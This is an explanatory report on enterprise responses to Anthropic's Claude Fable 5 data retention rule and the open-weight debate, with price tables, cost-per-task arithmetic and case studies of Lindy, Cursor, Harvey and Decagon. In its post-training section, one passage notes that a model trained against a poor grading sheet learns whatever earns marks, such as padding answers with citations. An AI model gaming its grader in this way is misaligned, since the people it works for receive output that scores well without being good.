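Within a day of Fable 5's release, Microsoft stopped its employees from using the model while its lawyers studied the data retention rule. Microsoft feared that staff might inadvertently share customer data or corporate details, which a rival company could then see during an investigation, according to Okemwa's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*, which cites The Verge. Microsoft kept selling Fable 5 to its customers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Tells Employees To Avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and its staff could still use the Claude models that had zero retention.

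Microsoft's decision is unusually clear evidence about motive. It blocked Fable over the retention rule but kept the other Claude models. Neither price nor a general dislike of Anthropic can explain that choice. The rule kept a large customer away from Fable, but Microsoft's employees fell back on other Claude models, so the episode is not evidence of a move to open-weight models.

Other customers also objected. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the file-storage company Box, predicted on an earnings call that Anthropic would change its stance "because they'll see it in the revenue". Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes the remark and calls the rule a big unforced error, because OpenAI and other rivals had continued to offer zero data retention.

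On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards alongside Fable 5.1. The data must still be stored, but customers can now store it themselves, in their own cloud accounts and under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the stored traffic for signs of serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer's own staff to review. The system is free, though customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. More than 100 customers helped design it, including Wells Fargo and other large banks.

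The new system resolves much of the objection about who holds the data. It also makes the June rule look hasty, because Anthropic evidently could meet its safety aim without storing the data itself. But it took nearly three months of work with customers and cloud companies before Anthropic could announce a way to do this, and the roll-out had yet to begin. Until the system was ready, Anthropic could have either withheld Fable from these customers or exempted them, and in September it chose to exempt them.

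The 30-day rule is still in force in December 2026. It now covers Fable 5.2 as well as Fable 5 and 5.1, and the corresponding Mythos models. Eligible customers can use the three Fable models with zero retention until they move to the new system, but Anthropic may withdraw this temporary exemption.

The exemption also suits a bank better than a startup, because it covers a customer's own internal business applications. A company that sells a product built on Claude must agree terms with Anthropic before it can extend zero retention to its own customers, and Anthropic offers this for "certain products". A legal startup that promises law firms it will store nothing therefore needs Anthropic's consent to use the best Claude model in its product, and may be reluctant to ask if it fears Anthropic as a competitor.

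In August, OpenAI introduced a policy similar to Anthropic's, according to The Stack. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep advertising the contrast with Anthropic, so its move suggests that misuse spread over many requests is a real problem, and that Anthropic did not invent it to get customers' data.

### The open-weight letter

The third decision concerned what other companies may release. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, the first 25 signers published Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

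Much of the letter is about money and independence. The signers argue that open weights let an organisation reserve the most capable models for the hardest problems and run cheaper, specialised ones for everything else, which is the argument for routing. They add that competition among models drives down costs, and that a company that can run a model on its own machines controls its data and isn't locked into one supplier.

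The signers concede that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, arguing that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. They want the law to target unlawful copying through distillation without restricting the technique itself, which the whole field uses.

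Dario Amodei responded on 27 July with a post called *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban and explained why he thought one would be useless. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it for military dominance or repression. He argued that American businesses' use of Chinese models doesn't affect that danger, since the worst model might be one that a government trains in secret. His second fear is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. He thinks open weights add to that risk, but that the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies, so banning those companies from using the models would not stop the attackers.

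Amodei also wants America to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He wants policies to deter industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chip supply would allow. And he wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Anthropic did not sign, although Amodei agreed with the signers that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He disagreed with them about defence. He thinks a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a vaccine or other defence would take years to deploy. He wants tests before release to settle such questions. The signers also favour rigorous testing, but they expect outsiders to do much of it by studying the weights after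 release, when a bad result would come too late to withdraw them.

### The charge of self-interest

A ban on Chinese models would have helped Anthropic's sales most directly, because its American customers would have lost their cheapest alternatives. Amodei rejected a ban and acknowledged that it would protect American AI companies from competition. His rejection counts against the simplest version of the charge, although publicly calling for a ban would also have infuriated customers who were already complaining.

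The three measures Amodei does support would all tend to slow down the companies that make the cheap models. With fewer chips and less distillation, Chinese developers would fall further behind, and the next GLM or Kimi would be a weaker substitute for Claude. The same tests may also be harder for open models to pass than for closed ones. If a closed model fails a biology test, its developer can add a filter and try again, but users can remove a filter from an open model. So a startup that wants to leave Anthropic could lose some of its options even without a ban.

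In its analysis of Anthropic's proposals, the law firm Mishcon de Reya found the concerns about cybersecurity credible, but warned that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers. Vishal Misra made a similar criticism in the Journal, but also questioned Anthropic's motive. Kevin Bryan's defence was based on the same kind of concern about misuse that Mishcon de Reya found credible.

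Anthropic is most open to criticism on distillation. Besides Mark Suman's objection in the Journal, Axios reports that critics consider Anthropic poorly placed to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit over pirated books. The comparison is embarrassing, but it doesn't show whether distillation helps a hostile government catch up. The two sides partly agree on policy, since both want targeted action against abuse. They would probably disagree about what counts as abuse, and any future law would have to define it.

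The letter's signers had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models. Telnyx, one of the original 25 signers, runs its agents on Z.ai's models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that pay for AI. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's reply as self-interested would have to dismiss most of the letter for the same reason.

Anthropic's safety explanations are easier to believe when a decision hurt its own business. The retention rule annoyed some of its largest customers and brought it little commercial benefit if it kept its promise about the data, so the safety explanation is fairly convincing. The limits on AI development fell mainly on rivals and researchers, while Anthropic went on using its best model for its own research. Both safety and self-interest were reasons to impose these limits, so an outsider can't tell which one motivated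 the company. Refusing to sign lost Anthropic goodwill a few months before its stock-market listing. Amodei had also set out both of his fears in an essay six months earlier, well before Kimi K3 appeared.

People at other AI companies were also concerned about the speed of AI development. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to help develop ways to slow frontier AI development. Anthropic supported it. A few days later, Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

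Some people thought Anthropic was not cautious enough. The people who protested outside its San Francisco offices in November seemed, from their slogan, to fear AI itself. Their complaint is nearly the opposite of the founders', so if Anthropic loosened its rules to please the founders, it would anger the protesters.

Anthropic's motives may not matter much to a customer. A bank that can't let a supplier store its data could not use Fable in June, however sincere Anthropic was. Some of the resentment in the Journal's article was about motives, but a restriction can lead customers to take their work elsewhere even if they don't resent it.

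### What researchers used afterwards

There is very little evidence that AI researchers switched models because of these decisions. The available evidence mostly shows how some of them felt. Lambert wrote that he could not trust Fable in his own field, and that Anthropic's actions had "galvanized" the people he knew who build open models. He also mentioned that Nvidia had released a large open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the week before. Lambert and the people he described already preferred open models, so their anger is weak evidence about anyone else. He also published on the day Fable was released, before Anthropic had made the limits visible.

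The best evidence would be a count, from papers or a survey, of the models researchers used before and after June. Even that would be hard to interpret. Researchers who study the inside of a model need its weights, so many used open-weight models long before Fable. The June shutdown also kept everyone off Fable for a time, whatever they thought of the company.

Meta is the clearest case of a named research group changing its behaviour, though for different reasons. Mann reports in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* that Meta strictly limited how engineers in one AI division could use Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Teams were told in one memo to pause some tasks because the tools' output might end up in Meta's training data and cause a serious dispute with its partners. Meta was also trying to wean itself off expensive outside coding tools.

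Meta's limits applied to OpenAI's product as well as Anthropic's, so they were not a protest against Anthropic in particular. They show a practical problem for anyone who trains models. If a closed model's terms forbid using its output to build a competitor, engineers have to keep that output out of their training data, which is awkward when the same tool writes much of their code. An open-weight model with a permissive licence avoids this problem.

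Researchers who disliked the restrictions also had a strong reason to keep paying if they needed the model's performance. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, wrote at the launch that Fable 5 outperformed basically every other public model he had used "by a considerable margin".

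## What the models cost for the same work

Fable 5 was also by far the most expensive of the models that companies were comparing in July. Its output cost $50 per million tokens, compared with about 87 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a comparison The Next Web made in its headline. Developers charge separately for input, the text a customer sends, and output, the text the model writes. All prices here are in dollars per million tokens.

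| Model | Date of price (2026) | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | July | $10 | $50 |
| Kimi K3 | July | $3 | $15 |
| GLM-5.2 | July | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | July | $0.435 | $0.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | $4 | $20 |
| GLM-5.3 | September | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, off-peak | September | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, peak | September | $1.32 | $3.96 |
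| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | October | $0.15 | $0.60 |

The Claude prices after July come from Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the Kimi price comes from Kimi's documentation. The GLM-5.3 price comes from *glm-5.3 and glm-5.3-flash Are Live* (2026) by APIYI, a reseller that says it charges the same as Z.ai.

The 87-cent price lasted less than three months. DeepSeek launched V4-Pro in April at $3.48 for output, which was already a fraction of the frontier price according to Willison (2026) in *DeepSeek V4*. On 22 May it cut the price by 75%, to 87 cents, and called the cut "permanent", according to karozieminski (2026) in *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified*. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* still listed the lower price in early July. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its prices and began charging double during Beijing working hours. During those hours, V4-Pro's output now costs more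 than at launch, although its input costs less ($1.32 against $1.74). Beijing working hours fall at night in the United States, so American companies mostly avoid the doubled prices.

In July, output from Anthropic's best model cost 57 times as much as output from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. By the autumn, DeepSeek had raised its prices and Anthropic had cut its own, which reduced the ratio to between 10 and 20. The gap stayed wide for customers who could use DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash, which came out in September.

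Open-weight models were also no longer the cheapest. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna, on sale since 22 September, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, less than V4.1 Flash. Yotta Labs rents out open-weight models, so it had no reason to advertise this. Claude Sonnet 5.5, at $2 and $10, costs less than Moonshot charged for Kimi K3 in July.

### Why open-weight models are cheap

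Z.ai paid to train GLM-5.2 and then published the weights, so other firms that host the model need to cover only their machines, their staff and some profit. Anthropic has to recover the cost of training Claude from what it charges customers to use it. An open-weight developer also has training costs, but once other firms have its model, it cannot charge much more than they do. Moonshot set its $15 price for Kimi K3 on 16 July, eleven days before it was due to release the weights.

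Competition among hosts hasn't lowered prices much. LLM Stats lists two outside hosts that charge the same as Z.ai for GLM-5.2, as does Cloudflare. The exception is Doubleword, whose *GLM-5.2* lists the model at $0.93 and $3.00, about a third less, and at half those prices for customers who can wait for their answers.

Doubleword runs a compressed version of the model, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Compression saves memory and money but can make the answers slightly worse. Engineers at Lindy, the AI assistant startup, got different scores when they tested the same model at several hosts, and guessed that some hosts were running compressed versions. Customers choosing a host therefore have to test the quality of its answers as well as compare prices.

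The Next Web attributes low prices in China to cheaper electricity, less local resistance to new data centres, and companies' willingness to accept thin margins to win market share. It also says export controls pushed Chinese developers to get more out of weaker chips. These reasons probably matter for DeepSeek's own service, but they can't be the whole explanation, since Cloudflare, an American company, sells GLM-5.2 at Z.ai's price.

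The models' design reduces the computation they need wherever they run. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, or weights, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network. Each token uses 49 billion parameters, about 3% of the total, so the model needs far less computation than its size suggests. According to Gartner, V4 needs 27% of the computation and 10% of the memory that its predecessor needed on long inputs. DeepSeek (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash stores conversation text in a quarter of the fast memory it took before, which matters because agents reread that text constantly. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size or design, so outsiders can't tell how much of the price gap comes from efficiency and how much from margin.

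### From price per token to cost per finished task

A customer wants a bug fixed or a contract reviewed, and two models may use very different numbers of tokens to do it. Even a token is not a fixed amount of text. Anthropic notes that Claude models since Opus 4.7 divide text differently from earlier ones and may use up to 35% more tokens for the same passage. A cheap model may also fail more often, and somebody has to notice when it does. The sum a buyer needs is roughly this:

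**Cost per finished task = (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) ÷ success rate + cost of checking**

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate accounts for retries. If a model succeeds half the time, a finished task takes two attempts on average. The cost of checking includes the failed attempts, since a person has to look at every attempt to know which ones failed.

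For the same money, GLM-5.2 can write about 11 times as many tokens as Fable 5. But agents read far more than they write, and GLM-5.2 can read only 7 times as many tokens for the same money. Caching, in which the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the agent sends it again, narrows the gap further. Anthropic charged $1 per million cached tokens for Fable 5, less than 4 times the $0.26 that Cloudflare charges for GLM-5.2. Anthropic now charges $0.20 for Fable 5.2, so rereading cached text costs less on its best model than on GLM-5.2 at Cloudflare, though Anthropic also charges a premium to store the text.

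The example below uses real prices from July, but the other numbers are illustrative. The assumptions are that GLM-5.2 needs twice as many tokens as Fable 5 and fails more often, that there is no caching, and that a person paid $90 an hour spends five minutes checking each attempt.

| | Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per attempt | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Output tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 40,000 |
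| Token cost per attempt | $5.00 | $1.30 |
| Success rate | 90% | 60% |
| Token cost per finished task | $5.56 | $2.16 |
| Checking, at $7.50 per attempt | $8.33 | $12.50 |
| Total per finished task | $13.89 | $14.66 |

GLM-5.2 costs much less than Fable 5 in tokens but slightly more overall. With these numbers, the two models cost the same when checking each attempt costs about $6. If an automatic test can check each attempt for a few cents, GLM-5.2 costs less than half as much as Fable 5. So cheap models suit work that software can check, or work where a mistake does little harm.

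The formula also assumes that a failed task might succeed on the next try. Some tasks are beyond a model, and retrying them only adds to the bill. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*, Jon Gordner, who runs the startup Comment.io, said a cheaper model is not worth it if his company has to "spend two or three more weeks fixing its mistakes". NPR discloses that Anthropic supports it financially, although most of the people in its report favour the cheaper models.

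### Cursor's test of a split job

The most detailed public comparison comes from Cursor, the coding company. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes how Cursor had a group of agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust, using only SQLite's documentation. (The Next Web describes the task as building a web browser, but that was an earlier Cursor project.) Planner agents broke the job into pieces and worker agents wrote the code. Cursor tried different models in the two roles.

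With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, the job cost $10,565. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as worker, it cost $1,339. Nearly all the difference came from the workers, which cost $9,373 on GPT-5.5 and $411 on Composer, as dsebastien notes in *Cursor Agent Swarms*. The cheaper combination did the job at least as well, since its program passed every test, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

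Cursor sells Composer, so it had an incentive to publish this result. The result also comes from a single, unusually convenient project. SQLite has detailed documentation and a large set of ready-made tests, so checking the work cost almost nothing. Its source code is public, and the models had probably seen it in training. Most companies' programs have none of these advantages.

The test is also only indirect evidence about open-weight models. Cursor built Composer on Kimi K2.5 but sells it as a closed product. The Claude planner handled a small share of the tokens but accounted for two thirds of the $1,339 cost. A company that copied this arrangement would still pay Anthropic more than anyone else and would pay OpenAI nothing.

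Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ran a larger test of 358 coding tasks in June. Composer 2.5 cost an average of 7 cents a task, according to Amplifying. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting cost $4.14, almost 60 times as much, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. In its faster mode, Composer cost 44 cents a task, which lowers the ratio to about 9, so a claim that one model is "60 times cheaper" depends on the settings used for both. In Cursor's own usage data, covered in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Opus 4.7 was also nearly ten times as expensive per request.

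### What Lindy found

The best-known figure from a company that moved is Lindy's saving of about 90%, which applies to the traffic it switched. Lindy's engineers describe the move more carefully than its founder, Flo Crivello, did to the press. Škvorc writes in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek* that Lindy moved most of its traffic from Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini to V4 Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models. Lindy still uses Sonnet when a user chooses it or a task needs a stronger model.

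V4 Flash did not match the old models at first, so Lindy rewrote its prompts, the instructions it sends with each request, until the scores on its own tests "roughly matched". Škvorc gives no scores, so an outsider can't tell how close the match was. Lindy also wants its users to believe that the assistant is as good as before, and the post ends by inviting readers to apply for a job at Lindy. Lindy's decision to keep the cheaper model after watching whether users stayed is better evidence than its test scores.

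The saving was also smaller than the difference in list prices. Several Sonnet models cost $3 for input and $15 for output, while DeepSeek charged $0.14 and $0.28 for V4 Flash in July. If Lindy was using one of those Sonnet models, the list price fell by a factor of 21 for input and 54 for output, but its bill fell by a factor of ten. Lindy rents V4 Flash from Atlas Cloud, which may charge more than DeepSeek, and this could explain part of the gap. V4 Flash may also use more tokens, and some of Lindy's traffic went to Gemini before the switch.

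The 90% figure also excludes the engineers' time. Sawers reports in *AI startup Lindy saves millions by migrating from Anthropic to DeepSeek* that the move took far more effort than Lindy expected. The effort was worth it for Lindy, which saved millions of dollars, but a company that spends $2,000 a month on Claude might never recover the cost of switching.

Crivello said he would return to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek*. This suggests that he didn't leave out of distrust.

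### How the gap in ability varies by task

Experts told NPR in July that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind American ones. In June, researchers had told the Journal the lag was four to six months. A lag in months is hard to use in the formula because the success rate depends on the task. The scores below, in percent, come from Yotta Labs' copy of the table DeepSeek published with V4.1 Flash in September. GPT-5.6 Sol was a leading OpenAI model that summer.

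| Kind of task (test) | V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (DeepSWE v1.1) | 74.2 | 66.9 | 73.0 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 90.6 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| Harder command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 31.2 | 37.9 | 39.9 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 54.8 | 48.8 | 45.8 |
| Expert questions, no tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 36.8 | 42.0 | 44.5 |

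The open-weight models keep up on programming, business workflows and the easier command-line test, but fall behind on the harder one and on questions that require broad expert knowledge. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9 on the harder command-line test, nearly twice V4.1 Flash's original score. An October update raised V4.1 Flash's score to 42.3. That put the cheap model ahead of Sol, which belongs to the previous generation of closed models, but the best closed model, now Astra, had a larger lead than before.

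These are DeepSeek's own figures, and developers choose which tests to publish. Artificial Analysis ran some of the same tests in September and confirmed that V4.1 Flash was much better than V4 Flash at business workflows and hard command-line tasks, and no better at expert questions. But it scored V4.1 Flash at 69% on AutomationBench, where DeepSeek had reported about 55%. Comparing DeepSeek's table with Anthropic's makes little sense when two testers can differ by about 14 points on the same model.

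More capable open-weight models usually cost more, too. Kimi K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on many tests, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, and its output cost 17 times as much as V4-Pro's. V4 Flash is the clearest exception. The version DeepSeek released on 31 July came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of complex coding and autonomous software work, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026), at a small fraction of the price.

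### Why the bills became urgent in 2026

Rising use, as well as price, alarmed finance departments in 2026. Cheap models had existed for years, but companies were now using more tokens. In the Artificial Analysis test, Composer 2.5 used an average of 1.4 million tokens per coding task, or about a million words. An agent can use that many in nine minutes, while an employee asking a chatbot questions would take a long time.

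At the same time, suppliers stopped absorbing the cost of heavy use. GitHub moved Copilot, its coding assistant, from a flat rate to usage-based charges. From 20 July, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its more expensive plans up to a limit, but people on standard seats had to buy credits at API rates on top of the seat fee, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026). A company that pays by usage can't know its bill in advance, as it could with a flat fee, because the total depends on what hundreds of employees ask their agents to do that month.

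Many companies had set their 2026 budgets before any of this happened. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said the company had used up its AI budget for the year in about three months. An unnamed consultant claimed that an unnamed client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month, according to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*. The same report cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

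Match Group, which owns the dating app Tinder, had planned to spend $5 million on AI in 2026. That figure has since risen to about $10 million, after its chief executive asked the company to become more "AI-native", according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Group implements AI spending budgets for employees*. An average software engineer there uses about $600 of tokens a month. Match Group now requires staff to justify using the most expensive models, and it plans to slow hiring to help pay for its remaining AI use. Lindy's Anthropic bill had grown larger than its payroll for about 25 employees.

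## How a company moves work to open-weight models

Lindy replaced one model with another for most of its traffic. Other companies moved more selectively. Some sent easy requests to a cheap model and kept Claude for the rest, some divided large jobs among several models, and a few trained an open-weight model on the kind of work they do. Harvey, the legal AI startup, has tried all three approaches.

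### Routing

A company that wants to route its work starts with a record of the requests its software already sends to Claude. Most products make a few types of request repeatedly. An email assistant, for example, summarises threads, finds free hours in a calendar and drafts replies, so its engineers can sort thousands of requests into a dozen types. For each type, they pick some real examples, write down what a good answer looks like, and run several cheap models on them. If a cheap model does well enough, the company uses it for that type. In daily use, a small program called a router identifies the type of each incoming request and sends it to the right model.

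SmartBear, an IT software company, was still running such tests in August, as Kulp (2026) reported in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*. Fitz Nowlan, its vice-president of AI and architecture, said it would start routing some prompts to an open-weight model if the benefits outweighed the costs. Nowlan saw the advantages of these models as lower cost, faster answers, and less risk that an AI lab would launch a competing product. That risk is also the founders' complaint about Anthropic.

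The food-delivery company DoorDash sends what its technology chief calls "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web reports that Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by pushing staff towards Kimi and GLM.

A router wastes a little money if it sends an easy request to Claude, but it can cost the company far more if it sends a hard one to the cheap model and nobody notices the bad answer. Many companies therefore add a second step, in which they try the cheap model first, check its answer, and send the request to the stronger model if the answer fails.

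A company can save on tokens by trying GLM-5.2 first and sending only the tasks it fails to Fable 5. In the illustrative coding task from the cost comparison, GLM-5.2 costs $1.30 an attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while Fable 5 costs $5.00. Using both costs an average of $1.30 + 0.4 × $5.00 = $3.30 per task in tokens, about a third less than sending everything to Fable 5. But 40% of the tasks then need a second check. If a person does the checking at $7.50 a time, that adds an average of $3.00 per task, more than the $1.70 saved.

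Escalation also needs a check that can catch the failure, and no cheap test can detect that a meeting summary left out the key decision. The examples also become outdated when customers start using the assistant for something new, and the router will sort those requests into the old categories until someone notices.

### Dividing one job among several models

An agent's job may take hundreds of requests, only a few of which are hard. After the subscription ban, running Telnyx's 1,000 agents at Anthropic's API rates would have cost about $100,000 a day, or $100 per agent. The company kept Fable for the part of the job where a strong model seemed most useful.

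Fable turns the goal into a plan made of smaller tasks. Open-weight models carry out the tasks, which uses most of the tokens, and OpenAI's Sol reviews the results. Using another developer's model for the review makes some sense, because a model may overlook mistakes that it would make itself.

The $100,000 explains why Telnyx moved, but it isn't the amount Telnyx saved, since Telnyx never paid that bill and the new system has its own costs. Telnyx still pays for Fable and Sol. It also owns the machines on which it has hosted GLM-5.2 since June, according to its announcement (Telnyx, 2026). It rents out the model on those machines too, so the arrangement it described to the press closely resembles a service it sells.

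This method fails worst when the plan is bad. The workers follow it, and the reviewer needs the original request to detect that their tidy work solves the wrong problem. Information also gets lost because each worker sees only its own piece. Short tasks gain nothing from the method, since a plan for a two-line email would cost more than the email.

In July, Harvey used the opposite arrangement, in which GLM-5.2 did the work and could call Fable 5 when a task looked hard. This avoids paying for a planner on every job, but the cheap model has to detect when a task is too hard for it.

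One of Harvey's experiments suggests that models need training to do this well. In the *Tenet Research Preview*, GLM-5.2 coordinated the reading of documents for a company merger and tended to delegate too little of the reading to its helper models. Extra training raised the share of grading points it met from 46.1% to 60.1%, largely because the model delegated more. The experiment tested how a model delegates reading, so it is only indirect evidence about when a model will call Fable.

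### Post-training and Harvey's margins

Harvey had a more urgent reason to cut costs than most companies. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, which for Harvey include its model bills. Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to about minus 50% by June, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). By June, it was spending about $150 to serve customers for every $100 they paid, before any spending on marketing or research.

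Lawyers used Harvey's agents much more after a March update, and Harvey says its token use grew twentyfold during the year. An unnamed person gave Bloomberg the margin figures, and Harvey declined to comment on them.

Post-training can lower a company's model bill by making a cheap model good enough to replace an expensive one at a particular kind of work, and by teaching the model to use fewer tokens. To do this, the company needs weights it is allowed to modify, a large set of practice tasks, and a reliable way to grade the answers.

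Harvey built Tenet, the model it announced in August, from Kimi K3. It hired lawyers to invent disputes and case files, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*, and says it used no customer data. This produced about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a short instruction like one a senior partner might give, a folder of documents, and a grading sheet with about 50 pass-or-fail points.

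During training, the model attempts each task eight times. A second model, Kimi K2.6, grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the steps in the better attempts more likely. Concise work scores slightly higher, which reduces the cost of running the model later. The whole process took two months on about 150 Nvidia B300 chips. Moonshot AI dates the announcement to 20 August, 24 days after it published K3's weights, so Harvey presumably had early access or counted earlier work in the two months.

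Fireworks AI, the hosting firm that helped train Tenet, reports that Tenet met every grading point on 19.7% of tasks in Harvey's own test of long legal tasks, compared with 10.8% for unmodified K3. An attempt cost $5.92 with Tenet and $5.62 with K3, which works out to about $30 per fully correct task with Tenet and $52 with K3. Tenet still got something wrong on about four tasks out of five, so a lawyer would have to check all of its work.

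Some of Tenet's other gains came from the software around the model. On a test of corporate-law tasks devised by the data company Mercor, Tenet scored 74.0%, about 15 points above K3's published score of 58.8%. But Harvey reports in an appendix that unmodified K3 scored 67.5% in Harvey's software, so the training added about 6.5 points on that comparison.

Harvey's gross margin turned positive after Tenet's launch, and Bloomberg's sources credited both the launch and other changes in how Harvey uses AI. The other changes may have mattered more. Harvey called Tenet a research preview and wrote that it still needed more computing power to bring the work into its product, and Bloomberg reported the recovery only a month later. Routing ordinary work away from Claude and GPT could account for much of the recovery.

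Harvey's narrower models show larger savings than Tenet does. Harvey trained a version of GLM-5.2 to fill in tables from thousands of documents, and that model gave better answers than the strongest alternatives at about a tenth of the cost. A small Qwen model, trained on the files of a fictional law firm, cut the cost of a search by 90%. Harvey planned to add these models to its product over time.

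Anthropic made the opposite point to investors at a forum in its offices. According to Constantin, it noted on a slide about companies that train models in-house that Harvey still relied on Opus for the hardest work. Anthropic had an obvious reason to say so shortly before its stock-market listing, but Tenet's 19.7% makes the claim believable.

Post-training fails if the grading is poor, because the model learns whatever earns marks. A grading sheet that rewards citations can produce a model that pads its answers with them. The training can also go out of date quickly. Harvey was using a trained GLM-5.2 in July and had moved its main effort to K3 by August. The practice tasks carry over to a new base model, but the company has to pay for the training again.

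### Other companies that train their own models

Decagon, which sells AI agents for customer service, was well ahead of Harvey. *Introducing Decagon Labs* (Lu, 2026) reports that in March more than 80% of the company's model traffic already ran on models it had trained itself. Decagon uses many small models, each with one function, such as detecting when a caller has finished speaking or when an answer is made up.

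Decagon's chief executive, Jesse Zhang, says cost was not the main reason the company moved to open-weight models. In *Everyone is wrong about open source AI in the enterprise* (2026), he explains that callers won't wait eight seconds for each reply. Decagon therefore needs small, fast models, which are good enough only after heavy training on the exact task, and the frontier labs don't really sell that combination. Decagon is an exception to the usual accounts of the shift because it would have needed weights it could modify even if Claude had been cheaper and Anthropic more popular.

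Zhang also thinks most companies should wait. A company that is still working out what its agent should do is better off with the smartest general model, because it would otherwise keep retraining a small one. Training a model also takes plenty of data and people who know how to do it. Decagon employs human annotators and a research team, and has built its own systems for training and testing.

Cursor used a longer process to make Composer 2. It first gave Kimi K2.5 more general training on data with a lot of code, then had it practise in a close imitation of Cursor's editor, as Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Abridge, which makes AI software for doctors, is building a clinical model on Nvidia's open weights, which avoids the objections to Chinese models. Detail, the bug-finding startup, uses custom models alongside GLM. Its founder, Dan Robinson, told the Journal that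 the company first finds a model that works well and that its engineers like, then looks for a way to control the cost, according to 智东西.

### Where the model runs

A company that has chosen an open-weight model still has to decide whose computers will run it. The developer's own API is the simplest choice, and it usually has the newest version first. If the developer is Chinese, though, the requests go to a company subject to Chinese law. If its servers are in China, answers also take longer to reach American users.

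An American host solves both problems. It runs its own copy of the weights, so the customer's requests go to the host instead of the developer, though the customer still has to trust the host with them. On Microsoft's cloud, for example, Microsoft handles purchasing, identity and billing for Kimi K3 while Fireworks runs the model, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). A host with data centres in several places can also keep delays short, and Microsoft says Decagon uses its cloud in this way.

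Hosts make mistakes, and customers may find them hard to diagnose. In *AWS Support* (2026), an April post on Amazon's help forum, a customer reported that two Kimi models on Amazon's service had begun returning only exclamation marks after working correctly earlier that day.

Open weights don't always leave hosts free to undercut the developer. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million in a year. Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of what the big cloud companies earned from K3, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*, which cites Reuters. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, 30% would be $4.50, slightly more than GLM-5.2's full output price.

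A company has the most control over its data when it runs the model on its own machines. Iz Beltagy, who directs AI research at the Allen Institute for AI, told Kulp that this matters most in regulated industries such as finance and healthcare. Beltagy also sees interest from companies that have finished experimenting and now have enough traffic to worry about the cost of each request.

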